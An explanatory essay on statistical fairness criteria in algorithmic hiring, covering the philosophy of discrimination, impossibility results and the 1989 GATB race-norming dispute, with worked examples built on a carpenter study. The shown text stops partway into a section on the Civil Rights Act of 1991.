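# Can statistical fairness criteria capture what fairness and discrimination mean in algorithmic hiring?

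## How hiring algorithms are judged: statistical criteria and moral concepts

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, screen, rank and assess people for jobs. The tools range from simple filters, such as a check for a driving licence, to machine-learning models that score recorded video interviews. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources and note that the average job posting draws over 100 candidates, which partly explains the demand. There is a persistent worry that the tools turn people away because of race, sex, age or disability, or in ways that track those characteristics.

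Researchers and auditors mostly use statistics to judge whether hiring software is fair. They compare groups of applicants and check whether the software selects them at equal rates, makes mistakes about them at equal rates, or gives them scores that predict equally well. Philosophers and courts use the words "fairness" and "discrimination" differently, and they disagree among themselves. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, was early to describe this gap, arguing that "fairness", as machine-learning researchers use it, is best understood as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas. Whether a statistic can capture fairness depends on what it measures and which of these ideas is meant.

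### From applicant data to a recommendation

Most of these systems use supervised learning, in which a program generalises from past cases with recorded outcomes. A developer collects data on past workers or applicants. Each record holds features (X), such as questionnaire answers, words in a résumé or moves in a screening game, and a label (Y), the outcome the employer wants to predict. The program searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. The rule gives a new applicant a score (R), often meant as the probability that this person will be a good hire. A cut-off then converts the score into a recommendation to advance or reject. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, a cut-off of one half on the true probability minimises the number of mistakes. An employer who considers a bad hire worse than a missed good one would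 set it higher.

Judgments of a hiring algorithm depend heavily on its label, the outcome it is trained to predict. No data set records whether someone "would be good at this job", so developers use what they have: supervisors' ratings, length of stay, or simply whether a person works at the firm, in which case the model scores applicants by their resemblance to current employees. Fabris and colleagues describe problems with these records. Stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Workers who are harassed may leave sooner, and a model that predicts tenure can then give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. Each round of decisions also generates data for the next. An algorithm can therefore predict its label very well while reproducing the prejudices of past managers. The same caution applies to validity, which is how well a test score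 predicts job performance. It is often given as a correlation, which can be high even when the performance ratings are biased.

Even after race and sex are deleted from the data, a model can often predict them by combining enough ordinary features, many of which are weakly correlated with group membership. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic because it is correlated with that characteristic or partly constitutes it.

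### The criteria

The common criteria for yes-or-no decisions all come out of a two-by-two table, which sets the decision (Ŷ = 1 for selected, Ŷ = 0 for rejected) against the truth (Y = 1 for qualified, Y = 0 for unqualified). Suppose that 100 people from group a and 100 from group b apply for a job, and that 50 of the former and 20 of the latter are in fact qualified. Those shares, 0.5 and 0.2, are the groups' base rates. Suppose the software then sorts the applicants like this:

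| | Qualified (Y = 1) | Unqualified (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (Ŷ = 1) | True positives: 40 in group a, 16 in group b | False positives: 10 in group a, 16 in group b |
| Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | False negatives: 10 in group a, 4 in group b | True negatives: 40 in group a, 64 in group b |

*Equal selection rates* means that the software selects the same share of applicants from each group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b), where G is the group and the bar means "given". This criterion is also called statistical parity, demographic parity or independence. The software in the example fails it, since it selects 50 of 100 people from group a and 32 of 100 from group b. Practitioners often report the gap as an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio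 below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. Adverse impact is a gap large enough to need justification under the tests in the US guidelines.

Fabris and colleagues warn that subtracting the rates instead of dividing them hides large disparities when few people are selected. If an employer takes 1 applicant in 100 from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.1.

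*Equal error rates*, also known as equalized odds or separation, concerns the columns of the table. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the software rejects, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a). The criterion holds when each rate is the same in every group, as it is in the example. The software wrongly rejects 10 of 50 qualified people in group a and 4 of 20 in group b, and wrongly selects 10 of 50 unqualified people in group a and 16 of 80 in group b, so all four rates are 20%.

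The denominator of the false positive rate is easy to get wrong. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, divides by everyone who is actually negative, which in hiring means the unqualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by everyone predicted to be positive, which gives a different quantity. In the example, it would be 20% for group a and 50% for group b, so the example would fail the test of equal false positive rates instead of passing it.

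For an applicant, the harmful error is the false negative, in which a qualified person is denied a job she could have done. Much of the wider fairness literature grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. There "positive" means high risk, so the harmful error for a defendant is the false positive. Some researchers require only that false negative rates be equal across groups and call this "equal opportunity", although the criterion guarantees less than the name suggests.

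The argument for equal error rates is that the software's mistakes should not harm one group more than another, as they do when one group's qualified members are rejected twice as often as another's. Against this, *Classification* points out that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates. Enforcing equality then means predicting less accurately for at least one group than is possible.

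*Equal predictive value* (predictive parity) concerns the rows of the table. The share of selected people who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a), must be the same in each group, and so must the share of rejected people who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, G = a). The example fails both conditions. Of the people selected, 40 of 50 in group a are qualified but only 16 of 32 in group b. Of those rejected, 10 of 50 in group a are qualified and 4 of 68 in group b. An employer who knew this would have reason to trust the recommendation less when it concerned someone from group b, which is the usual complaint against such a tool. The same table passes on error rates, and the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ and the software makes mistakes, apart from degenerate cases.

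*Calibration within groups* applies to the score before any cut-off. It requires that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified in both group a and group b, and likewise for every other score: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = r. A slightly weaker condition, sufficiency, requires only that the share of qualified people at each score be the same across groups. Relabelling the scores turns a score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one. A calibrated score can still produce unequal predictive values once an employer applies a cut-off. If the selected members of group a mostly scored 0.9 and those of group b mostly 0.6, a larger share of those selected from group a will turn out to be qualified.

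Calibration also tends to require little extra effort. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained on US census data from California, Texas and Florida to predict income, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women, with no adjustment for fairness. This happens when the features reveal group membership, as they usually do. A vendor who advertises calibration may therefore have done nothing beyond training the model competently.

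These criteria matter most for hiring, but Hedden lists eleven in all, including equal overall accuracy and equal average scores among people who are actually positive.

Statistical criteria differ in how much an auditor has to know. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Calculating the share of qualified people among those selected also requires some record of how the hired performed. For false positive and false negative rates, the auditor needs to know whether each applicant was qualified, including those the employer rejected, and an employer seldom finds out how they would have done. This is probably part of why selection rates are prominent in audits, whatever their moral importance.

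None of the criteria requires inspecting the software, which is convenient when a vendor keeps its model secret. If every variable is binary and there are two groups, eight numbers are enough to determine whether a criterion holds. *Classification* acknowledges that the criteria therefore do not reveal what caused a gap. A difference in selection rates can come from a spiteful manager or from a society that gave one group better schools. Most of the moral concepts depend in some way on the difference between such causes.

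### What fairness might require

A familiar account of fairness is that like cases should be treated alike, but it is hard to say which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that both sides of the COMPAS debate could appeal to this principle, and the same is true in hiring. One could argue for equal error rates because two qualified applicants are alike in being qualified, or for calibration because two applicants with the same score are alike in everything the employer can see when deciding. Sometimes fairness even seems to mean ignoring real differences. Airports, for example, screen everyone's bags, although passengers do not all pose the same risk.

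Other complaints involve no comparison. An applicant may object that the software is inaccurate, or that nobody will explain why it rejected her. Her complaint can be valid even if it applies equally to every group, and in that case comparing groups won't reveal the problem.

The philosopher John Broome offers a more exact theory. In his sense, a claim to a good is a duty owed to the person herself to let her have it, and fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When a good can't be divided, as a job can't, Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance matches the strength of her claim. Equal error rates only loosely resemble such a lottery. Qualified people in each group have the same average chance of selection, but a fixed program that rejects a person once will reject her every time it gets the same file. It is also doubtful that applicants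 have a claim to a private employer's job, rather than just to proper consideration.

Broome's theory of fairness is strictly comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that people who all get the same amount, however small, "have been treated with perfect fairness". The statistical criteria share this feature to an uncomfortable degree, since software that rejects every applicant has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* recounts that several later writers have wanted to add a non-comparative part to the theory, so that it also matters whether people get what they have a claim to.

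Equality of opportunity is the idea closest to how people ordinarily talk about hiring. *Philosophy*, a chapter of an online course on fair machine learning, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, formal equality of opportunity, requires that anyone may apply and that employers assess applicants only on relevant criteria. An employer can meet this standard while selecting nobody from some group, provided the criteria are relevant to the job. The stronger form, which John Rawls called fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with similar innate talent and ambition have similar prospects whatever their social background. It therefore covers schooling and upbringing, long before anyone applies for a job.

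The formal and Rawlsian conceptions lead to very different readings of a gap in selection rates. *Philosophy* describes a case in which women and men have the same innate potential to become data scientists, but stereotypes steer women away from the necessary courses, so fewer female applicants are qualified. On the formal conception, an employer who selects fewer women may have done nothing wrong. On the Rawlsian conception, something has gone wrong, though the employer is not necessarily at fault, and equal selection rates would be a poor remedy if they put people into jobs they had not been prepared for. The chapter suggests training and mentoring alongside the hiring decision.

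Suppose instead that the women are just as qualified but biased ratings hide it. Then the employer fails even the formal test, because it is not assessing their actual qualifications. The same numbers are consistent with both cases. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook that contains *Classification*, describes a position between the formal and the Rawlsian one. On this view, a decision-maker should discount some present differences between people because they result from past injustice or misfortune. The employer would therefore have to know the history behind the gap before deciding what to do about it.

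### Discrimination, and what makes it wrong

Discrimination is narrower than unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition, on which something is discriminatory when it disadvantages a person because of a trait she has. This definition leaves open whether the act is wrong and what "because of" means, and much of the philosophical dispute is about the second question.

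Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in US law, is the use of a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An employer who never thinks about race might hire only people with a high-school diploma, in a place where a smaller share of Black people than white people have finished high school. This rule does not disadvantage anyone because of race if "because of" refers to the employer's motives, but it does if the phrase refers to whatever causally explains the disadvantage.

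The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson defends the narrower reading. He doubts that indirect discrimination is really discrimination, though there may be good reasons to outlaw it. He argues that, on the broader reading, a state that fails to increase funding for middle schools would also be discriminating, since that omission too does the most harm to groups that are already behind.

Indirect discrimination involves a practice that disadvantages a group and lacks justification. Unequal selection rates are evidence only of the disadvantage. A minimum height for firefighters, for example, would exclude more women than men, but whether it is objectionable depends at least partly on whether firefighters need to be tall.

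Philosophers also disagree about why discrimination is wrong, and the answer affects what an auditor should measure. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because it harms people, and he gives special weight to harm to those who are already badly off. Much of this harm is cumulative, since each rejection adds a little to a pattern that holds a whole group back. On this account, selection rates are highly relevant because they measure who ends up without the job.

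Two objections stand out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion. One is that a single employer may contribute too little to the pattern to matter. This objection seems weaker when one vendor's model screens applicants for many firms, because a person rejected once may be rejected everywhere. The other is that discrimination can be wrong even when it is harmless. In one example, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women and conceals the reason. She promptly finds a better-paid job, and nobody ever learns why he fired her. Many people think he has still wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the case reveals a bad character and not a wrongful act, but not everyone will accept this.

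Eidelson's own account fits the case better. On this account, discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, and it is disrespectful when the person deciding fails to give someone's interests the same weight as other people's. This is hard to apply to software, which does not deliberate in the relevant sense. Binns concludes that accounts based on mental states do not transfer naturally to algorithms, but allows that the people behind a system may have had bad intentions or negligently overlooked disparities it produces. Negligence seems more important in practice. An employer who has never checked whether its software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men might be showing the lack of concern that Eidelson has in mind. In that case, the wrong could lie in ignoring the error rates rather than in the rates themselves. Two firms could also have identical selection and error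 figures even though only one chose its screening questions to keep women out.

Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, whatever the decision-maker's state of mind. An act demeans someone when the person doing it has power over her and the act expresses that she is of lower worth, given what acts of that kind have come to mean in a society. Refusing to hire women has this meaning because of its history, unlike refusing to hire people with long surnames. Critics reply that social meaning has no moral weight of its own, since a tourist who unknowingly utters a slur and hurts nobody seems to have done no wrong.

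Hellman's separate objection to indirect discrimination is that it compounds injustice. If past discrimination in schooling left members of a minority with fewer qualifications, an employer who screens on qualifications extends that injustice into their working lives. Hellman treats this as a reason against the practice that other reasons can outweigh. Accuracy does not remove this reason, so even a perfectly calibrated score could be open to the objection.

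Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination involves several wrongs, all of them ways of failing to treat people as equals. *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman 2020), a comment on Moreau's book, lists them as subordination, infringement of deliberative freedom, and denial of access to basic goods. People have deliberative freedom when they can decide where to work, whom to associate with or how to present themselves without always having to treat some trait of theirs as a drawback. A man who wonders before each application whether to shorten his foreign-sounding name has lost some of this freedom, even if the employer would have hired him. A two-by-two table would show lost access to jobs but not this loss of freedom. Some critics doubt that the wrongs are distinct, and suspect that lost freedom and lost goods matter only where they help to keep a group subordinate.

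### Four things "capture" could mean

The question of whether a statistical criterion captures fairness or discrimination can mean four different things, and people who argue about particular tools do not always say which they mean.

The most ambitious claim is that the criterion defines fairness, so that being fair just means having, say, equal error rates. Computer scientists often speak of "definitions of fairness". Hedden replies that the criteria are "clearly not definitions, strictly speaking", and charitably interprets the claim as being about necessary conditions for fairness. He seems right that they are not definitions, because people who disagree about whether fairness requires equal selection rates are not misusing the word, as they would be if one of the formulas gave its meaning.

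A criterion is necessary for fairness if every fair system meets it, so a single fair system that violates the criterion shows that it is not necessary. The criterion of equal selection rates seems to fail this test. Where base rates differ between groups, an algorithm that predicted everyone's performance perfectly would violate it, and Hedden thinks such an algorithm would presumably not be unfair for that reason alone. A Rawlsian might answer that the hiring process as a whole is still unfair because of how the base rates came to differ. The disagreement is then about whether to judge the prediction, the decision or the society.

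A criterion is sufficient for fairness if every system that meets it is fair, so a single unfair system that meets it is a counterexample. *Classification* gives a counterexample for equal selection rates, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully in the first and carelessly in the second. More unqualified people are hired from the second group, and its hires perform worse, which looks like proof that the group is less able. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the company has long hired mostly from the first group and knows much less about the second.

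The most modest claim is that violating a criterion is evidence of a wrong, but not itself the wrong. Hellman takes this position about differences between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Such a difference can arise because someone weighed the two errors differently for each group, or merely because base rates differ. Hedden notes that the strength of this evidence depends on background facts such as base rates and how many clear and borderline cases each group contains.

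The four claims have different consequences for people who build or audit hiring systems. If a criterion defined fairness, a developer could make the software fair just by adjusting it until it met the criterion. If meeting the criterion is only necessary, a system that fails is unfair, but one that passes may be unfair too. If it is only sufficient, a system that passes is fair, but one that fails may still be fair. An auditor who treats the criterion as evidence has to investigate further after either result, because unequal rates might come from a biased label, a proxy, an unjust school system or a manager's intention, and any of these can be present even when the rates are equal.

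## The US aptitude test that was fair by one definition and unfair by another

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is a set of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor tests. In the 1980s, the US Department of Labor's Employment Service used it to decide which job seekers local offices should refer to employers. The GATB predates machine learning but closely resembles hiring software. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) note in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that test questions correspond to a model's features, and that scoring a test usually amounts to running a simple linear model.

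A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, published a report on the GATB in 1989. The report's data include a case in which the test fails two statistical fairness criteria, so that white workers could complain under one and Black workers under the other.

In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Gottfredson, a critic of the report, describes how the dispute began. By 1980 researchers at the Employment Service had concluded that the GATB helped predict performance in virtually all jobs and was not biased against Black or Hispanic people. But Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and someone one standard deviation below a group's average typically outscores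 only 16 per cent of that group.) An employer who took referrals strictly by score would have seen few Black applicants and risked a lawsuit.

The agency's solution was within-group scoring, also known as race-norming. Local offices converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, using separate tables for Black people, Hispanic people and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for a white or Asian applicant. Applicants did not know about the conversion, and Gottfredson thinks few employers understood it. The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee had examined the test and the scoring.

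### The carpenters

In *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, the committee's main example is a study of 136 employed carpenters. The carpenters took the GATB, and their supervisors rated their work. The committee then chose arbitrary cut-offs for passing the test and for counting as a good worker.

| | White, passed | White, failed | Black, passed | Black, failed |
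|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good worker | 60 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor worker | 9 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

If employers had hired exactly those who passed, the criteria would have come out as follows.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (good workers among all) | 71 of 91 = 78% | 16 of 45 = 36% |
| Selection rate (passed among all) | 69 of 91 = 76% | 13 of 45 = 29% |
| Good workers among those who passed | 60 of 69 = 87% | 8 of 13 = 62% |
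| Good workers among those who failed | 11 of 22 = 50% | 8 of 32 = 25% |
| False negative rate (failed among good workers) | 11 of 71 = 15% | 8 of 16 = 50% |
| False positive rate (passed among poor workers) | 9 of 20 = 45% | 5 of 29 = 17% |

The impact ratio is 0.29/0.76, or about 0.38, far below the four-fifths mark.

By the standard of equal predictive value, the test looks too hard on white carpenters and too lenient towards Black carpenters. Among those who passed, 87 per cent of the white carpenters were good at their jobs, compared with 62 per cent of the Black carpenters. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters were good at their jobs, compared with a quarter of the Black carpenters.

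But the test was unfair by the standard of equal error rates. A good Black carpenter had a 50 per cent chance of failing, compared with 15 per cent for a good white carpenter. A bad white carpenter was also much more likely to pass than a bad Black one. Overall accuracy was fairly similar, at 78 per cent for white workers and 71 per cent for Black workers, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed most of this disparity.

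The committee took the unequal predictive values to mean that the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance. But even a calibrated score can give unequal predictive values once someone applies a cut-off, so the table alone can't show overprediction. Testing for it requires comparing people with the same score, which the committee did in 72 other GATB studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. At the average white score, Black workers' ratings were about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The overprediction therefore seems real but modest, if one trusts the ratings.

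### Why both criteria could not hold

When the base rates differ, it is arithmetically impossible for a test that makes mistakes to meet both criteria, however well the Employment Service designs it.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN good workers. The test passes all of them except the false negatives, which leaves (1 − FNR)pN true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of good workers among those who pass. For every good worker who passes, there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV poor workers who pass. Multiplying this by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives. Finally, dividing by the number of poor workers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

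FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states the relation in this form. The carpenters' figures satisfy it, as the figures in any such table must. For white carpenters it gives (71/20) × (9/60) × (60/71) = 9/20, or 45 per cent. For Black carpenters it gives (16/29) × (5/8) × (8/16) = 5/29, or 17 per cent.

If a new test gave Black carpenters the same predictive value as white carpenters, 87 per cent, and the same false negative rate, 15 per cent, the groups' false positive rates would differ only because of p/(1 − p). This ratio is 3.55 for white carpenters and 0.55 for Black carpenters. The false positive rate would therefore remain 45 per cent for white carpenters and would have to be about 7 per cent for Black carpenters. Making the false positive rates equal as well would mean giving up either equal predictive values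 or equal false negative rates.

When base rates differ, both criteria hold in full only if the test makes no mistakes. If no poor worker ever passes, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, but equal predictive value also concerns the people who fail. If the test rejects some good workers, at the same rate in both groups, good workers will make up a larger share of the failures in the group with the higher base rate.

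Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In her data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any cut-off that made a "high risk" label equally accurate for both groups necessarily gave them different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have not yet been divided into pass and fail. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in every group, and the same average score for unqualified people in every group. The last two generalise equal error rates. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

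Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of its members who are qualified. Suppose that in both groups, qualified people have an average score of y and unqualified people an average score of x. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x(1 − p)/p = 1 − y. With the carpenters' base rates, (1 − p)/p is 0.28 for white workers and 1.81 for Black workers. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person must score 0 and every qualified person must score 1.

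Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the test with interviewers would not avoid the problem. Fairness may still be possible, because one of the three conditions may not be necessary for it.

### What test psychologists already knew

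The 1989 committee had reached much the same conclusion in words, writing that a test could be fair in both senses only if it predicted performance perfectly or if all groups had the same joint distribution of scores and performance. The committee drew on a debate among psychologists that began after Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employment discrimination.

In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the best-known early definition of test bias. It uses a regression line, fitted to everyone together, to predict performance from test scores. A test is biased against a group if the line consistently underestimates how well that group's members perform. This definition is closely related to calibration. Cleary compared Black and white students' SAT scores with their grades at three colleges and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found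 that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition does not account for what happens when an institution applies a cut-off to groups with different base rates. His own criterion requires the ratio of people selected to people qualified to be the same in each group. Among the white carpenters, 69 passed the test and 71 were good workers, a ratio of 0.97. Among the Black carpenters, 13 passed and 16 were good workers, a ratio of 0.81. On this measure the test disfavours Black workers, although much less than when it is judged by its error rates.

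In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists introduced the same criterion in 2016 as "equal opportunity". Also in 1973, Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, equal predictive value among those selected. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out the full versions of equal error rates and equal predictive value. Hutchinson and Mitchell match these proposals to their modern counterparts, and few of today's criteria are new.

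In 1971, Richard Darlington put the rival ideas on one scale, since each can be read as a view about how strongly test scores should be allowed to correlate with group membership. For example, suppose that group membership correlates 0.1 with job performance and that the test correlates 0.3 with performance, the committee's estimate for the GATB.

| Idea of fairness | Permitted correlation between group and test score | In the illustration |
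|---|---|---|
| Cleary: a score predicts the same performance in every group | group–performance correlation divided by test–performance correlation | 0.33 |
| Thorndike: selections proportional to qualified people | group–performance correlation | 0.10 |
| Darlington: no link between group and score among equal performers | group–performance correlation times test–performance correlation | 0.03 |
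| Equal average scores | zero | 0 |

The formulas, which assume that the variables follow a joint normal distribution, show an odd feature of Cleary's standard: the worse a test predicts performance, the more strongly its scores may correlate with race and still count as fair. Under Darlington's third criterion, a worse test's scores must correlate less with race. All of the definitions except equal average scores converge as the test's predictions approach perfection, so the dispute is largely about how to treat tests that predict poorly.

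Research on such definitions more or less stopped after a journal devoted an issue to them in 1976. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the competing criteria left no clear way to tell when one was preferable to another. Several participants in the debate had come to think that the choice depended on values the formulas left implicit. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to state how much they valued each outcome, including reducing disadvantage, and then to maximise expected value. Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that unequivocally showed whether a test was fair.

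### Good workers according to whom?

Thorndike also complained that the discussion assumed a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure of performance. The GATB studies had no such measure. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of the 1989 report, explains that in nearly all of them "performance" meant a supervisor's rating, usually on a standard descriptive scale. A carpenter counted as "good" if his supervisor had rated him above the committee's line. If stereotypes lower supervisors' ratings of Black employees, as Fabris and colleagues warn, the base rate of 36 per cent partly reflects the supervisors' bias.

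A small amount of bias in the supervisors' ratings would change these results. Suppose that supervisors had wrongly marked down three of the five Black carpenters who passed the test and were rated poor, and four of the 24 who failed and were rated poor. Then 11 of the 13 who passed, or 85 per cent, would really have been good workers. That is almost the same share as for whites, so the apparent leniency towards Black workers who passed would nearly vanish. But 12 of the 23 good Black workers would have failed the test, a false negative rate of 52 per cent, so their complaint would be as strong as before. Supervisors could also have been biased in the other direction, for instance if they were reluctant to criticise Black workers, and this would make the test look better for Black workers than it was. The table alone doesn't show which, if either, happened.

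The same doubt applies to the test's validity. Across the 72 studies, the average correlation between GATB scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.19 for nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, though some of that spread is chance because the average study included only 87 Black workers. The test may have measured Black workers' abilities less well, or supervisors may have rated Black workers less accurately. The committee mentioned possible bias in the ratings as a reason not to rely too heavily on these results. Auditors of modern hiring software face the same problem when the labels come from past managers' judgments.

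### Three ways to refer applicants

The committee compared several rules for deciding whom to send to an employer. Under *raw-score referral*, an office ranks everyone by unadjusted score and refers the highest scorers first. This fits Cleary's idea of fairness, since people with the same score are treated the same. *Within-group referral* ranks people by their percentile in their own group, as the Employment Service was already doing. In the simplest case, this means adding m to every minority applicant's score, where m is the gap between the majority's and the minority's average scores.

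*Performance-based referral* adds slightly less, (1 − r²)m, where r is the correlation between test score and job performance. If both are measured in standard deviations, and a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, a gap of m in test scores corresponds to an expected performance gap of only rm, because the test predicts performance imperfectly. That performance gap would in turn account for a gap of r × rm = r²m in test scores. The remaining (1 − r²)m is how much lower minority workers score, on average, than majority workers who do the job equally well. Adding this amount to minority workers' scores gives equally good workers in each group the same distribution of scores, and hence the same chance of referral.

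With r = 0.3 and m = 1, the performance-based adjustment is 0.91 of a standard deviation. This is close to the full gap that within-group referral closes, but only because the GATB predicted performance so weakly. If the test predicted perfectly, the performance-based adjustment would be zero, while within-group referral would still close the whole gap. Within-group referral aims to equalize selection rates, whereas performance-based referral aims to correct for the test's errors.

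The National Academies committee estimated the effects on the assumption that minority applicants averaged 0.9 of a standard deviation below the majority, that they made up 30 per cent of applicants, and that scores correlated 0.2 with performance within each group. When an office refers 20 per cent of the majority, the results are:

| Referral rule | Correlation of score with performance, both groups together | Minority applicants referred |
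|---|---|---|
| Raw-score | 0.22 | 4% |
| Within-group | 0.20 | 20% |
| Performance-based | 0.20 | 19% |

Raw-score referral thus has an impact ratio of about 0.2, and either adjustment brings it close to 1. The benefit of selecting by test is roughly proportional to the correlation, so adjusting the scores reduces that benefit by about a tenth. In a second set of estimates, which allowed for the test's overprediction of Black workers' performance, the adjustments reduced the benefit by about a fifth and raised referrals of minority applicants from 3 per cent to 16 or 18 per cent.

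The committee called the loss trivial when an employer takes one applicant in three, but conceded that it matters more when there are 10 or 20 viable candidates for each opening. It judged the harm that raw-score referral does to minority applicants "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance. Besides raw-score referral, the only race-blind option it compared was referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score. This sacrificed much more predictive power than either adjustment and still left the groups with markedly unequal referral rates.

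Gottfredson argues that the committee understated the test's validity, r, because it corrected too little for unreliable ratings and for the narrow range of scores among people already hired. A lower r makes the test seem less worth protecting and justifies a larger adjustment. But the share of the gap to be closed, (1 − r²), shrinks slowly as r rises. At a validity of 0.5, well above the committee's range of 0.2 to 0.4, the adjustment would still close three-quarters of the gap.

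### Who should bear the test's errors?

The committee based its case for adjusting scores on the GATB's weakness as a predictor, not on a claim that it was biased. A weak test screens out many people who would have done the job well, mostly people with low scores. It affects low scorers of every race in the same way, but a larger share of Black applicants have low scores, so a larger share of good Black workers are screened out. The committee added the moral premise that the test's inadequacies "should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination. It judged that referring applicants by raw score gained employers too little efficiency to justify that burden.

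This premise resembles Hellman's idea that a decision can compound an earlier injustice. It also explains why the committee gave more weight to error rates than to predictive values, a choice the figures alone cannot explain.

Gottfredson's main objection is that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. The committee described the adjustments as "scientifically justified" in its report, but nothing in the science favoured one way of calculating errors over the other. She seems right, although the committee did state its moral premise openly. Ranking by raw score is no more neutral, because it also involves deciding whose errors matter, in this case by giving priority to expected performance.

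She also argues that the remedy does not fit the complaint. If the wrong is that capable people with low scores lose jobs, then it also affects capable white applicants with low scores, who get no adjustment. Every Black applicant gets one, including those with high scores, and because offices refer from the top, the higher scorers benefit most. This is a serious problem for the committee if fairness is owed to individuals. The committee could reply that it was concerned with how errors fell on groups with a history of discrimination, but the capable white applicant with a low score would still get no help.

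Gottfredson used the carpenters to show what the committee's tables left out. In her simulation, the adjustment lets six more good Black carpenters pass, which cuts the false negatives from eight to two. It also passes 12 more poor ones, which raises the false positives from five to 17. The share of good workers among the Black carpenters who pass falls from 62 to 45 per cent, compared with 87 per cent among the white carpenters who pass. She worries that being Black would become a sign of being a poor worker. That would also hurt the good Black carpenters, since managers might discount their abilities.

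The simulation rests on 45 people and some assumptions about who would move, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the change is not in doubt. When base rates differ this much, giving good workers in both groups the same chance of passing makes a pass a less reliable sign that someone in the lower-scoring group is a good worker. Gottfredson adds that "good worker" covers both the barely adequate and the excellent, and that good white workers tended to outperform good Black workers. If so, some of the gap in false negative rates reflects real differences in performance among good workers.

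The committee proposed a compromise. An office would draw up one list by raw score and another by within-group score, then refer everyone on either list, so nobody would lose a referral they would have had under one rule alone. But employers would have no more jobs to fill, and the committee admitted that white applicants could complain that the extra referrals diluted their chances.

### Is the correction itself discrimination?

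In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This summary of the ban comes from Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, course notes on an article by the psychologists Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk. The ban covers both within-group and performance-based referral. It would also cover a hiring tool that equalised error rates by setting different thresholds for women and men, a standard technique in the machine-learning literature.

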